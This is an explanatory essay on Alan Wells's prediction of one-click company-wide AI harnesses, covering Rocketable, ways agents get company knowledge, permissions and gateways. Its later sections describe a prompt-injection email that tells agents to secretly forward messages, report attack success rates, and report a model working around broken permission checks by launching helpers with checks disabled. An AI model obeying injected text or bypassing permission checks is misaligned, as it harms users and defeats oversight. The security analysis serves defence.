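# Alan Wells's August 2026 prediction of one-click, company-wide AI

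## The prediction and the company behind it

On 24 August 2026 Alan Wells, the founder of a small San Francisco software holding company called Rocketable, posted a prediction on the social network X. He predicted that within six months (by 24 February 2027) chief executives would face the new question of whether to install advanced AI across their whole company with one click. They would be installing a "company AI harness", his name for a single layer of software that all of a company's AI systems share.

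RuntimeWire appears to be the only outlet that covered the post, and its report mixes Wells's words with its own explanation of them. Wells used the terms "company AI harness" and "superintelligence", the second for what the harness would bring into the company. One-click installation is the substance of the forecast, but little can be concluded from the exact wording of that part.

Wells does not define superintelligence. The word usually means AI that outperforms the best people in nearly every intellectual field, which would make his forecast very bold. But he used it more loosely when he launched Rocketable, writing of "superintelligent agents within each function" of a company. That suggests software that beats people at customer support or marketing, for example, and a forecast about such software would be much more modest.

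Wells's forecast is also about whether the product will be offered, not whether chief executives will accept it or whether the AI will do the work once installed. He would still have been right if a vendor put such a product on sale on 23 February 2027 and nobody bought it. A company that spent a year successfully fitting AI into every department would not be evidence for the forecast, because nobody would have offered it a way to do so with one click.

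### Models, agents and harnesses

A model is the trained program behind a service such as ChatGPT. It takes in text and produces text in reply, but by itself it cannot read or change a company's records. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using software tools as well as answering in text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies it with information, tools, limits and feedback. A connector is a link that lets an agent read from a business system, such as a customer database, or act in it.

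Suppose a customer writes to a software company to complain of two charges for the same month. A model alone could draft a courteous apology, but it would have no means of checking whether the second charge exists. Inside a harness the work goes differently:

1. The harness assembles the model's context, which is the information the model has in front of it when it acts. Here that means the complaint, the refund policy and a list of the tools it can use.
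2. The model outputs a request to look up the customer's payments. The harness sends the request through a connector to the billing system and adds the result to the context: two payments of $30 on the same day.
3. The model outputs a second request, to refund one of them. The harness checks this against an approval rule, a rule that sets out which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent. If the company lets agents refund up to $50, the money goes back at once. If the limit is $20, the request waits for a member of staff.
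4. The model drafts a reply to the customer, and the harness stores a record of each step.

The parts of a harness can be ordinary. An engineer writing for freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, built one for a coding agent from a type checker (a program that catches mismatched kinds of data), a test runner, a rule on how much of the code the tests must cover, and a text file of instructions. The engineer then spent less time on the code and more on designing checks and reviewing what passed them. The engineer argues that an agent's speed is worthless when nobody trusts its output, and that a good harness lets one person ship what used to take a team.

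Both of those cases involve one agent with one job. A company AI harness would have to serve agents in support, engineering, finance and marketing at the same time, which is harder, as the double charge shows. A refund fixes the problem for one customer, but if a fault in the checkout code caused the second payment, hundreds of other customers may have paid twice too. Someone has to report the fault to engineering, correct the accounts and decide whether the repair should come before the feature due that week. In a company run by agents, the harness would have to handle the coordination that people in most companies do by talking to each other.

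### From a golf app to a holding company

Y Combinator's *Rocketable*, the company's profile on the website of the accelerator that backed it, describes Wells's decade of work on automation: robotaxis at Cruise, self-driving trucks at Uber and an irrigation assistant for farmers at a start-up called Tule. In 2023 he bought a small, profitable software business on Acquire.com, a marketplace for such sales. It was a golf app, according to WordSpike's *Building a One Person, Billion Dollar Software Company* (2025), a machine-made summary of a pitch Wells later gave to an investor. He could not afford staff, so he did every job himself for a year, and he reckons he spent more of that time with language models than with people.

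The commercial AI products he tried disappointed him because they always needed an operator, and he wanted tools he could push to full automation. He writes that his own prototypes did better with less effort, partly because the business was small enough for a model to read almost all of it. Rocketable grew out of that experience. It plans to buy software products that already have customers and revenue, and to replace the teams that run them with agents.

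At launch, Wells was looking for products that made $250,000 to $600,000 a year in profit. *Rocketable, Inc*, from the investment database Preqin, instead gives a threshold of at least $500,000 in annual revenue. He planned to buy larger businesses over time to force himself to take on harder kinds of automation. But he expects the portfolio to grow mainly by adding a great many small products for niche users. According to WordSpike, one of his models is Constellation Software, which has bought more than 500 software businesses and sold only one.

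In the long term, Wells wants to turn running a software business into a reinforcement learning problem, which a system solves by trial and error against a score. The score would be financial. Agents would try many versions of a feature or an advertisement in parallel, keep the ones that earned more, and copy a winning method to every product in the portfolio at once. He hopes this would uncover business strategies that no person would have found.

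Y Combinator, which funds start-ups in batches, accepted Rocketable for Winter 2025, and Wells presented it at the accelerator's Demo Day on 12 March that year as a one-person, billion-dollar company. In a post on X that day, the investment firm Indie.vc (indievc, 2025) called this "a fairly outrageous idea" and announced that it was investing. The firm had been hoping to back the first business to reach $100 million in revenue with fewer than ten employees. It had decided to invest by the end of its first meeting with Wells, which it filmed.

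Rocketable later raised $6.5 million in a seed round, the first substantial investment in a young company. Preqin, a funding database, dates the round to May 2025, while VCBacked's *Rocketable*, from another funding database, dates the announcement to July. The deal may well have closed some weeks before the company announced it. The investors listed in the two databases include Y Combinator, True Ventures and Rebel Fund. Y Combinator's profile of the company lists a team of two.

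### What a company run by agents would need

In the launch text for Rocketable, Wells argued that models already had the raw intelligence for most jobs in a large software company, but that the tools to replace the whole staff with agents did "not yet exist". He listed four things that would still be missing even with an excellent agent in every department. The list is a reasonable first specification for what he now calls a company AI harness.

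The agents would need to work towards common goals. A support agent that tries only to please customers will grant refunds freely, and a finance agent that tries only to protect margins will refuse them, leaving the company without a consistent refund policy even though each agent does its own job well. Wells's second requirement is integration, so that agents collaborate across functions. His favourite example is again customer support, where most companies put a relatively unskilled first tier between the customer and anyone who can fix the product. Wells would give the support agent access to the source code and live databases, and let it propose a code change that solves the customer's problem.

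The third item is feedback. Wells wants to tune agents on product metrics and to judge automation by profitability, growth and retention (the share of customers who stay) instead of by intermediate steps. For example, an agent that closes 500 complaints a day looks productive by that count, but much less so if those customers cancel the following month. Retention, however, takes months to show and has many causes, so it is a slower measure and harder to trace to any one thing an agent did.

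Last, the agents would have to learn to allocate resources. Someone in every company decides whether the next $10,000 goes to advertising or repairs, and which of two good projects waits. This requirement is the closest to a chief executive's own job, which makes it an odd part of a forecast in which a chief executive still does the clicking. A harness sold to existing companies could meet only the other three requirements and leave the budget to people, and it would probably attract more buyers that way.

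Wells owns the businesses he automates so that he can accept the risks of early deployment, experiment quickly and keep the financial gain. Ownership also lets him ignore the "management fiefdoms, data silos, and corporate politics" that he says keep most companies from getting the most out of AI. His forecast is that someone will offer one-click installation to those same companies. By WordSpike's account, he also told Indie.vc that automation lowers productivity at first, while people supervise the agents and collect their failures, and raises it only later. If he was right about all this in 2025, a click could start an installation but could hardly finish it. The forecast could still come true, since it requires only the offer, but the offer would be weaker evidence that a company could run on agents.

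### Results, interests and rivals

Rocketable does not appear to have published any operating results. On his newsletter's introductory page, Alan Wells promises subscribers updates on what is working and what is not. Reletter's *Rocketable*, a directory listing from about December 2025, recorded seven issues, the latest five months old. The titles shown include an origin story, lessons from self-driving cars and an essay called "The Takeoff Has Started", and none mentions figures for a business that Rocketable runs. The Y Combinator profile also gives no revenue, profit or count of the businesses Wells has bought since the first. He may have made a great deal of progress in private, but the only public support for his forecast is his argument and his experience with one small app.

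Skyfall AI also buys businesses for AI to run. In *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in November that monthly revenue at one of the three had grown by 127.7%, while revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase. Revenue alone does not show how much of either result was due to the AI, since a new owner may also bring money and attention. Still, outsiders can examine these figures, and Rocketable has offered nothing comparable.

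Wells has a commercial interest in the forecast. He raised money on the thesis that agents will be able to operate entire companies, and Rocketable gains if investors and recruits believe this is months away. But Rocketable planned at launch to build the automation software for its own products and keep the profits in-house, so it would lose much of its advantage if every chief executive could buy an equivalent with a click. Owners of small software firms would also have less reason to sell to Rocketable.

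Two far larger companies were already selling company-wide agent software when Wells posted his prediction in August. OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which businesses build, deploy and manage agents, in February 2026, and Google launched its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April. Wells went further by predicting that such software would be easy to install and that one purchase would cover the whole business.

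## How agents get a company's knowledge

Models learn a lot about business in general during training, but almost nothing about one company's refund policy or last month's invoices. The harness has to put that knowledge into the model's context. It can include everything the company has, search for relevant passages when a task needs them, or keep a shared description of the company's data that agents use to query live systems. These methods need different amounts of preparation, which affects how close each could come to one-click installation.

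### Putting everything in the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the full-context method, the harness converts the company's code and documents to text, joins them into one long input and adds the task. The model receives this whole input at every step, so nobody has to guess beforehand which documents will matter.

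Wells built prototype tools that gave a model the full context of the first business he bought. On his Y Combinator profile, he lists this material as source code, help articles, blog posts, internal documentation, recent support issues and recent customer survey results. He writes that larger companies can give a model only the part of their material selected by editors, company policies or a search index. By his account, these prototypes outdid enterprise AI products whose makers had raised hundreds of millions of dollars.

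His explanation is reasonable. If a customer complains of a double charge, a model given all of the company's information can connect the complaint to a line of checkout code and to three similar tickets, even if nobody has linked them before. But Wells does not name the products he compared or give any measurements. He had also run the business alone for a year, so he knew better than any vendor what a good answer looked like, and that could explain much of the difference.

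An invented example shows how small the business has to be. Suppose it has 30,000 lines of code at 10 tokens a line, 200 help articles at 1,000 tokens each and 1,000 support tickets at 300 tokens each. The total is 300,000 + 200,000 + 300,000 = 800,000 tokens.

Leading models can just about hold that much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a context window of one million tokens for Anthropic's strongest public model. The software directory TrustList gives similar figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra* and *Gemini 4 Neon*, its entries for models that OpenAI and Google released in November 2026. The start-up Subquadratic put a model with a four-million-token context window on sale on 2 December, announcing it in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). The company's product page, *SubQ Savant*, lists the price.

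| Model | Context window (tokens) | Price per million input tokens | Cost of reading the example business once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8 | $6.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input | $16 for inputs above 272,000 tokens | $12.80 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | $3 | $2.40 |
| SubQ Savant | 4,000,000 | $0.10 | $0.08 |

The example leaves little room in the first three. Astra would have room for only 122,000 more tokens of input, and the example omits the blog posts, internal documents and surveys on Wells's list. An agent also needs room to work, because every record it looks up goes into the same window.

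Cost is a second limit. The agent that refunded a double charge in the earlier example called the model three times, and each call would include all of the company's information again. At Fable's full price, that reading would cost $19.20 for a $30 refund. Providers can reduce this cost by caching, which means keeping a processed copy of text that has not changed since the last request. Fable's discount for cached text is 98%, which cuts each later reading to about 13 cents. But an edit near the beginning of the text usually means the provider must process everything after it again, so caching suits material that changes slowly.

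A model may also make poor use of a full context window. Du and colleagues found in 2025 that models did worse on the same problems as the surrounding input grew, even when they could find all the relevant information. The newest models are much better at finding information. Subquadratic reports that Savant scored 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of artificial tests that mostly involve locating and tracking facts planted in long texts. A support agent with the same error rate would give wrong answers to 74 of every 1,000 customers.

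Savant also scored 84.5% on AA-LCR, which tests reasoning across several real documents, and 68% on LongBench V2, a set of multiple-choice questions on long texts. AA-LCR's document sets average only about 100,000 tokens, so the AA-LCR score is good evidence that Savant could reason over a thick file of contracts, but much weaker evidence that it could reason over all of a company's knowledge.

No context window on this list comes close to holding all of a large company's documents. Ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each total ten billion tokens, which would fill Savant's window 2,500 times or Fable's 10,000 times. Savant could read them all in pieces for only about $1,000, but its window would never hold more than a small part of them at once.

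Wells drew a similar conclusion from his own experience. He writes that his insight about full context is why Rocketable is a holding company instead of an ordinary product company, because "smaller is actually better" for a highly automated business. That is a good argument for buying small businesses such as golf apps, but it gives little support to a forecast about a product for chief executives in general, because most of their companies would need some other way to inform their agents.

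### Retrieving passages on demand

Retrieval gets round the size limit by giving the model only the text that seems relevant to a task. Before any agent starts work, the software splits the company's documents into passages of perhaps 500 tokens. It converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way, finds the 20 or so passages with the closest numbers and copies them into the context.

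With those settings, the model receives 10,000 of the large company's ten billion tokens, or one millionth. Its answer can only be as good as the passages the search selects. If a customer writes "you charged me twice" and engineers recorded the fault as "duplicate capture events at the payment gateway", the search may not match the two. It may also find the refund policy but miss an exception for annual subscribers four pages later. The model then has no sign that anything is missing, and it may confidently give the customer a wrong answer.

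Search is particularly weak on questions about totals. If 400 customers have complained about the checkout page and the search returns 20 of their tickets, the model can describe the complaints well but cannot determine how many there were.

An agent can reduce these failures by searching more than once. SiliconANGLE (2025) described one such product, Asimov, which answers questions about a company's software. Several small agents fetch data, and a larger "reasoning" agent combines their findings into an answer. A system like this can follow a lead from the refund policy to the payment code and then to the engineers' note. Each extra search takes time and costs money, and the agents still have to recognise each lead.

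Retrieval comes closest of the three methods to one-click setup for a large company. Software can index ten million documents without anyone explaining what they mean. For the same reason, it will index an outdated refund policy alongside the current one, and the agent will use the outdated policy if it matches the customer's wording better.

### Describing the company's live systems

A semantic layer is a shared description that every agent can consult to learn what a company's data mean and how they relate. It contains definitions, the location of each kind of record, and the links between systems. For example, it can show that customer 4417 in the billing system is the same person who uses a certain email address in the ticketing tool. The records can stay in their existing systems.

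Suppose the finance team asks how much revenue came last quarter from customers who had complained of a double charge:

1. The agent looks up "revenue" in the semantic layer and finds that it means payments received minus refunds, according to the billing system. It also finds that email addresses link billing records to support tickets.
2. The model uses those definitions to write a query, and the harness sends it through connectors to both systems.
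3. The systems return 212 customers and $19,080.
4. The model writes the answer and states which definition of revenue it used.

The model receives a few hundred tokens instead of thousands of invoices and tickets, and the figures are current. It can also answer questions about totals, which retrieval handles badly.

Someone still has to get the definitions right. *Starburst Context Studio Gives Every AI Agent the Same Definition of Revenue* (Smith, 2026) describes a large company where finance defines "revenue" one way, sales defines it another way, and an officially certified dashboard from two years ago uses a third definition. An experienced analyst knows the difference, but an agent without that experience may use whichever figure it finds first, and two agents may report different revenue to the same chief executive.

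Software can find all three definitions and draft a fourth, but it cannot decide which one the company will adopt. Finance and sales have to agree on one, and a sales team whose bonuses depend on its own definition may resist. Corporate politics of this kind, which Wells avoids by owning his businesses, would probably slow down an installation.

Definitions also go out of date. If a company starts selling annual plans, its old definition may count a whole year's payment in the month it arrives. Records can conflict too. The sales database might list a customer as active while the billing system shows that the customer cancelled in March, so the semantic layer needs a rule for which system to use. If the rule is wrong, every agent makes the same mistake, and no disagreement between them exposes it. But the company can correct the rule for all of them in one place.

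OpenAI built its Frontier platform around this method. In its launch post, OpenAI (2026) said that Frontier connects data warehouses (central stores of a company's records), customer databases, ticketing tools and internal applications, and called the result "a semantic layer for the enterprise". Customers don't have to move their data. OpenAI's agents, the customer's own agents and those bought from other vendors can all use this layer, so a support agent and a finance agent could in principle work from the same definition of a refund. The agents also store memories of past interactions to use as context for later work.

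OpenAI argues that many agent products fail because they lack context, since data are scattered across systems and each new connection becomes its own project. In its best example, engineers at one company spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents on Frontier gathered simulation logs, internal documents, workflows and code, and cut the search for a cause from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. The saving is impressive, but failed hardware tests are a favourable case because machines record them in detail. OpenAI does not explain in the launch post how Frontier chooses between conflicting records, or who writes its definitions.

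Google launched its counterpart, Gemini Enterprise, in October 2025 with connections to Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, the customer database Salesforce and the business software SAP. Such connections save a company a great deal of engineering work, but connections alone don't determine which figure an agent should use when Salesforce and SAP show different revenue for the same customer.

A company AI harness would probably combine all three methods. It could use a semantic layer for figures, retrieval for documents, and a large context window to hold what the agent has gathered for the task. A vendor could make the connections and indexing nearly automatic by February 2027. The customer's staff would still have to meet to agree on definitions, unless the vendor offered standard ones and the customer accepted them without review.

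### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Ioannis Antonoglou, co-founder and chief technology officer of Reflection AI, which makes Asimov, raised a harder problem in an October 2026 interview with the news site Semafor. Neely (2026), in *Data captures the output, not the work (Semafor)*, quotes him as saying that much of the context in a business is "we jump on a call, or someone shared something or said something". Neely, who advises companies on transformation, takes this to mean that businesses record the output of work but seldom the judgement behind it. For example, they keep the contract but not the reason a senior person rang one client before another.

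Suppose a company's customer support policy allows refunds for 30 days, but the head of support sometimes approves one after 45. She does this for customers who have recommended the product to others, which she remembers from phone calls. The ticket records only "refund approved". An agent that reads every ticket will learn that the company sometimes breaks its own rule, but not for which customers. It may refuse a valuable customer or start to refund everyone. A bigger context window would not help, because the reason for the exceptions is not in any file.

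Prakash (2026), in *Architecting for the Knowledge You Can't Capture*, calls such tacit knowledge "the hardest requirement in enterprise AI". Albergotti (2026), in *The AI era will redefine business*, reports Antonoglou's view that companies must throw out what they have done for decades and find new ways to measure and carry out their work, a change he expects to take a decade or two. A more modest remedy would be to transcribe the calls and ask the head of support for a one-line reason whenever she makes an exception. That would capture some of her judgement, although people often cannot fully explain their decisions and may not want every call on file.

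The strongest counter-argument to Antonoglou, in Neely's view, is that models may not need this knowledge because a sufficiently capable machine could learn the job from outcomes alone. It would try different refund decisions, see which customers stayed, and perhaps arrive at a better rule than the head of support's. Neely finds the evidence thin on both sides and is undecided.

Wells's plan to treat a business as a reinforcement learning problem is a version of this reply. He hopes for the business equivalent of "Move 37", a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Human experts had not expected the move, and it turned out to be excellent. Antonoglou worked on AlphaGo, so he knows what a machine can learn from results.

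Learning from outcomes is unusually easy in Go because the whole position is visible, every game ends in a clear win or loss, and a program can play millions of games against itself. A software company might settle 1,000 support tickets in a year, which is enough to learn something about refunds. But it might raise its prices only once, then wait months to see who leaves, and a competitor's new product could make it harder to tell why they left. Learning from outcomes should therefore work much better for frequent decisions with quick results than for the rare, slow ones that take up much of a chief executive's time.

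Today's models can also learn only in limited ways on the job. Understanding AI's *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* points out that a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned) are frozen after training, and that the model is much less able to learn new patterns from then on. An agent can keep notes on what worked and read them before the next task, and Frontier's memories appear to work this way. But the notes have to fit into the context window or be retrieved, so they are subject to the limits of whichever method is used.

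Some researchers want to remove this restriction. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, two founders of Oak Lab say they aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it always needs updating. Antonoglou has said something similar. The summary of his episode, Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, lists rapid learning through interaction and direct experience as the next frontier. If they are right, an agent would keep learning a company's business long after its one-click installation.

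The problem is especially awkward for Rocketable because it plans to replace the people who hold the unwritten knowledge. Wells did not face this with his first business, since he held most of that knowledge himself, but he would with a business run by a team of ten. During the early period of supervision that he expects, each correction would record a little of the team's judgement. A new owner who dismissed the team on the first day would lose the chance to record it.

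## How agents are given access and authority

An agent that has learned the refund policy still can't issue refunds until the company connects it to the billing system and decides what it may do there without asking. A company AI harness would need such settings for every agent, and the safest settings are rarely the quickest to set up.

### One refund from request to record

Take again the support agent that may refund up to $50 alone. A customer writes that the company renewed an annual plan she had cancelled, and she wants her $400 back. The refund goes through six stages:

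1. The model reads the ticket and outputs a request to use the refund tool, with the customer's number and the amount.
2. The harness passes the request to a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and the company's systems. The gateway checks the credential of the agent identity, which is the agent's own account. Permissions and a record of actions are attached to this account.
3. The gateway applies the company's policy. This agent may use the refund tool, but $400 is over its limit, so the harness holds the request for a person.
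4. The head of support sees the amount, the ticket and the agent's reasons, and approves the refund.
5. The connector instructs the billing system to pay. The billing system has its own rules and may still refuse, for example if someone has already refunded the payment.
6. The harness writes a log entry with the agent, the rule, the approver, the amount and the billing system's reply.

A $40 request would skip the fourth stage. In both cases the check happens outside the model, which makes it much harder to get around. If the company instead wrote "never refund more than $50" in the agent's instructions, a good model would nearly always comply, but a persuasive customer might talk it into an exception, which isn't possible with a gateway that compares two numbers.

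A rule of this kind can be a few lines long. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives an example that lets only a user named John process refunds. The software denies any action that no rule permits, and one rule forbidding an action overrides any that permit it. The example is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its code mistakenly permits only amounts below $500, so John could not refund exactly $500. A mistake that allowed larger refunds than intended would cost money, and a company-wide harness might contain hundreds of these rules.

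The example rule also applies to each request separately. An agent could stay within a $50 limit by splitting the $400 into eight refunds of $50. To prevent this, the company would also need a cap on the daily total and software to track it.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Employees can build workspace agents in ChatGPT and share them with colleagues. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways to connect such an agent to an app. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in to the app, and the agent works with that person's permissions. With an agent-owned account, everyone who runs the agent uses the same connection.

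Suppose an agent answers staff questions from a company's shared files, and a junior support worker asks it about next year's pay rises. If the agent uses her permissions, the file store blocks it from opening the salary folder, just as it would block her. But if the agent has its own account, and someone in human resources once gave that account access to the folder, the agent can read the salary document and summarise it for her. She then learns something she isn't allowed to see, even though every system has applied its rules correctly.

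Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* describes it as an attack in which a user tricks an agent into accessing things the user isn't allowed to access, though the support worker may have asked an innocent question. *AI Agent Authenticator* recommends borrowed permissions for most agents in Gemini Enterprise, because they usually act on someone's behalf.

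The risk grows when someone connects an agent they built through a personal account. OpenAI warns that other users may then reach the builder's data or act in the builder's name. It advises builders to use a service account (an account made for software) and to limit that account's access to what the job needs.

Agents cannot always borrow a user's permissions. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), agents in the messaging service Slack generally rely on shared connections, because Slack cannot pause a run while each user signs in. An agent that reconciles the accounts overnight also has no user whose permissions it can borrow. Borrowing can also give an agent too much access. An agent that runs with the chief executive's permissions can reach almost everything, while one with its own account could be limited to issuing refunds.

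One-click installation would probably favour agent-owned accounts because they need fewer sign-ins. If a company of 300 people connects five apps, agent-owned accounts would require five sign-ins, while end-user accounts could require 1,500 unless the company's login system handles them centrally. A vendor in a hurry would be tempted to use agent-owned accounts even though they create confused deputies, agents that can be led to use their access on behalf of people who lack it.

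The businesses Wells wants to build would have few employees whose permissions an agent could use. Most requests would come from customers, so a support agent would need its own account with access to every customer's records, and the harness would have to stop one customer from seeing another's. The harness could take the customer's ID from the login and add it to each request for records, so that the model can't choose whose records to open.

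### What the platforms check

In OpenAI's workspace agents, administrators decide who may use, build and publish agents, which apps the agents can reach, and whether they can make changes in those apps or only read. Each agent's builder sets its approval rules. By default, the agent asks a person before every write action, such as sending, editing or deleting, but the builder can set an action to "Never ask".

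Builders can narrow an action further with constraints, such as one that lets an agent send email only to addresses at the company's own domain. But a constraint covers only what the agent requests. In OpenAI's example, a builder can stop an agent from searching email for the word "confidential", but a search for something else may still return a message that contains it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also warns that limits on an app's live actions do not necessarily cover data that ChatGPT has already copied from the app.

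OpenAI describes approvals by type of action, not by amount. A company that wanted the $50 rule might therefore have to build two refund tools, one that issues refunds of up to $50 without approval and another that always requires approval.

OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record runs, messages, connector requests and changes to memory. Companies can export the logs as files that nobody can alter, and 99% of events appear in those files within 30 minutes. That is fast enough for an investigation or an audit, but usually too slow to stop an action such as a refund.

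Google splits this work across several products. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* explains that each agent gets a unique identity and a digital certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. When an agent acts for a user, the log shows both the agent and the user. If a company deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the replacement gets a new identity and none of the old agent's permissions. With the gateway, the system keeps users' passwords and access keys out of the agent's reach, so an attacker who misleads the agent cannot make it reveal them.

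Agent Registry is a library of the agents and tools that a company has approved. Agent Gateway sits between the agents and everything they connect to. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* says the gateway blocks unregistered tools by default, and administrators can give an agent access to one tool but not another, or let it read but not write. Administrators can also run the access checks in a trial mode that records violations without blocking them, which would help a company find out what a strict rule might break.

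Google has added a check by a language model because certificates and permissions don't show what the user asked for. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, administrators write rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. Before the agent acts, the model compares the proposed action with these rules and with the user's request. It would block an $89 refund under that rule, or an email if the user had only asked for a calendar summary. Writing rules in plain English saves programming, but a model's reading of a rule is less predictable than a comparison of numbers. Google recommends using this check in addition to fixed permissions.

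OpenAI gives much less detail about Frontier. Each agent has its own identity, with explicit permissions and guardrails. Neither the launch post nor Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* explains how Frontier checks requests or what happens when a request exceeds a limit.

| Control | What it can establish about the $400 refund | What it cannot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity | The request comes from the support agent and not from other software | Whether someone has misled the agent |
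| Agent Registry | The company has approved the refund tool | Whether the tool's supplier is secure |
| Agent Gateway | This agent may use this tool | Whether the customer's story is true |
| Semantic governance | The refund fits the user's request and the written rules | Whether $50 is a sensible limit |
| Frontier's identities and permissions | This agent has permission to make refunds | Whether this refund is a good idea |

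All of these controls would allow a $45 refund to a customer who has claimed one every month for a year. They would also let the agent refuse a $400 refund to a customer who spends $5,000 a year and is about to leave. Google has announced Agent Anomaly Detection, which combines statistics with a language model to flag unusual behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. This feature might detect the monthly claims, but the refusal would be harder to catch because cautious support agents normally decline large refunds.

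### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request, the company's policy and the attacker's text in the same context, and may treat all three as instructions. Support agents are especially exposed because anyone can write to them.

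In Google's example, Jordan tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha then sends an email with instructions for assistants to forward every incoming message to an outside address without alerting the user. If the agent follows these instructions, its request to forward the messages passes both the identity and permission checks, because the agent is genuine and has permission to send email.

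Google designed its check, which compares an agent's action with the user's request, for this kind of case. The check should work well when the request is narrow, such as for a calendar summary, but "process what you can" covers a great deal. Wells has in mind agents with goals as broad as improving customer retention, which would give the check even less to compare an action with.

Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection and publishes the results in their safety reports, called system cards. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the April results for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

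| Model | What the agent was doing | Safeguards around the model | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted environment | None | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | None | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | None | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Anthropic's safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
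| Mythos Preview | Operating a computer through its screen | None | 1 | 0.43% |

The same model was safe in one setting and very easy to attack in another, so a vendor's single security figure for "our agent" means little unless the vendor names the setting. Safeguards helped Opus 4.6 only modestly against a persistent attacker. Changing the model helped far more, cutting the attack success rate by a factor of about 40 in two months.

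Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed, but by less than simple arithmetic suggests. On a benchmark called ART, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time on one attempt and 4.8% of the time within 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance, the success rate within 100 attempts would have been 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. Some attacks probably fail however often an attacker repeats them. Attacks on the most vulnerable Gemini model on the same benchmark succeeded 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts. The difference between models matters for a company AI harness that accepts agents from several vendors, as Frontier does, because an attacker can target the weakest.

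Results since April have been mostly good. In June, Anthropic reported that its new model, Mythos 5, had the best score yet on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a positive headline. Both claims could be true, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on others.

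The most optimistic figure is for the later Claude Opus 5. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who put the success rate of injections at "~0" with three defences together: the model's own training, probes that look for injections, and the Auto Mode of the coding agent Claude Code. This is encouraging for coding agents, but a support agent that reads messages from strangers all day has a different job and may lack some of those defences.

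Agents can also be misled by false claims of authority. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a September 2026 system card, finds that resistance to injections had improved, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation it could not verify. The model also sometimes worked around broken permission checks. In under 0.01% of cases, it launched helper agents with those checks disabled. So if a ticket includes the line "your manager agreed to this refund yesterday", the harness should ignore the claim and look for the approval in its own records. It should also enforce permissions somewhere the agent cannot switch them off. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that does this by checking every action outside the agent's code.

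Fixed limits are useful because they still work after the model has failed. An attacker who takes full control of the support agent through a hidden instruction can get $50 from one request, but not $400. A daily cap on all refunds limits the attacker's total to $500 a day.

### Wide permissions and outside suppliers

The refund limit doesn't restrict the agent's other permissions. If the company connects the agent to the billing system through an administrator's account, it may also be able to change prices, export customer lists or redirect payments. Companies often grant wide access because it is quicker than working out exactly what access a job needs, and nothing seems wrong until an agent makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it.

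An attacker could use the support agent Wells wants to steal private data, because the agent would read messages from strangers, have access to the source code and live databases, and be able to send replies. Removing any one of these three abilities would make the theft much harder. For example, one agent could read the ticket and pass on only a customer number and a fault category, and another could investigate the database without seeing the customer's text, though some useful detail would be lost. Wells's plan to have the agent propose code changes is safer than letting it install them, provided that a competent person or system reviews the proposals.

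When a company deletes an agent, Google leaves the agent's permissions in the policy as inactive entries until an administrator removes them. No other agent can use them, since a replacement gets a new identity, but they make it harder to see who can do what.

Attackers can also enter through software a company buys from others. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that in October 2026, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic confirmed limited access but accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its data access to a minimum.

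Such weaknesses can run through several suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces another incident, at Anthropic, to a breach at its contractor Mercor, and traces that breach to one at the software supplier LiteLLM. A fourth company's false security credentials allegedly led to the LiteLLM breach. Anthropic could have inspected Mercor carefully and still missed a problem two suppliers away.

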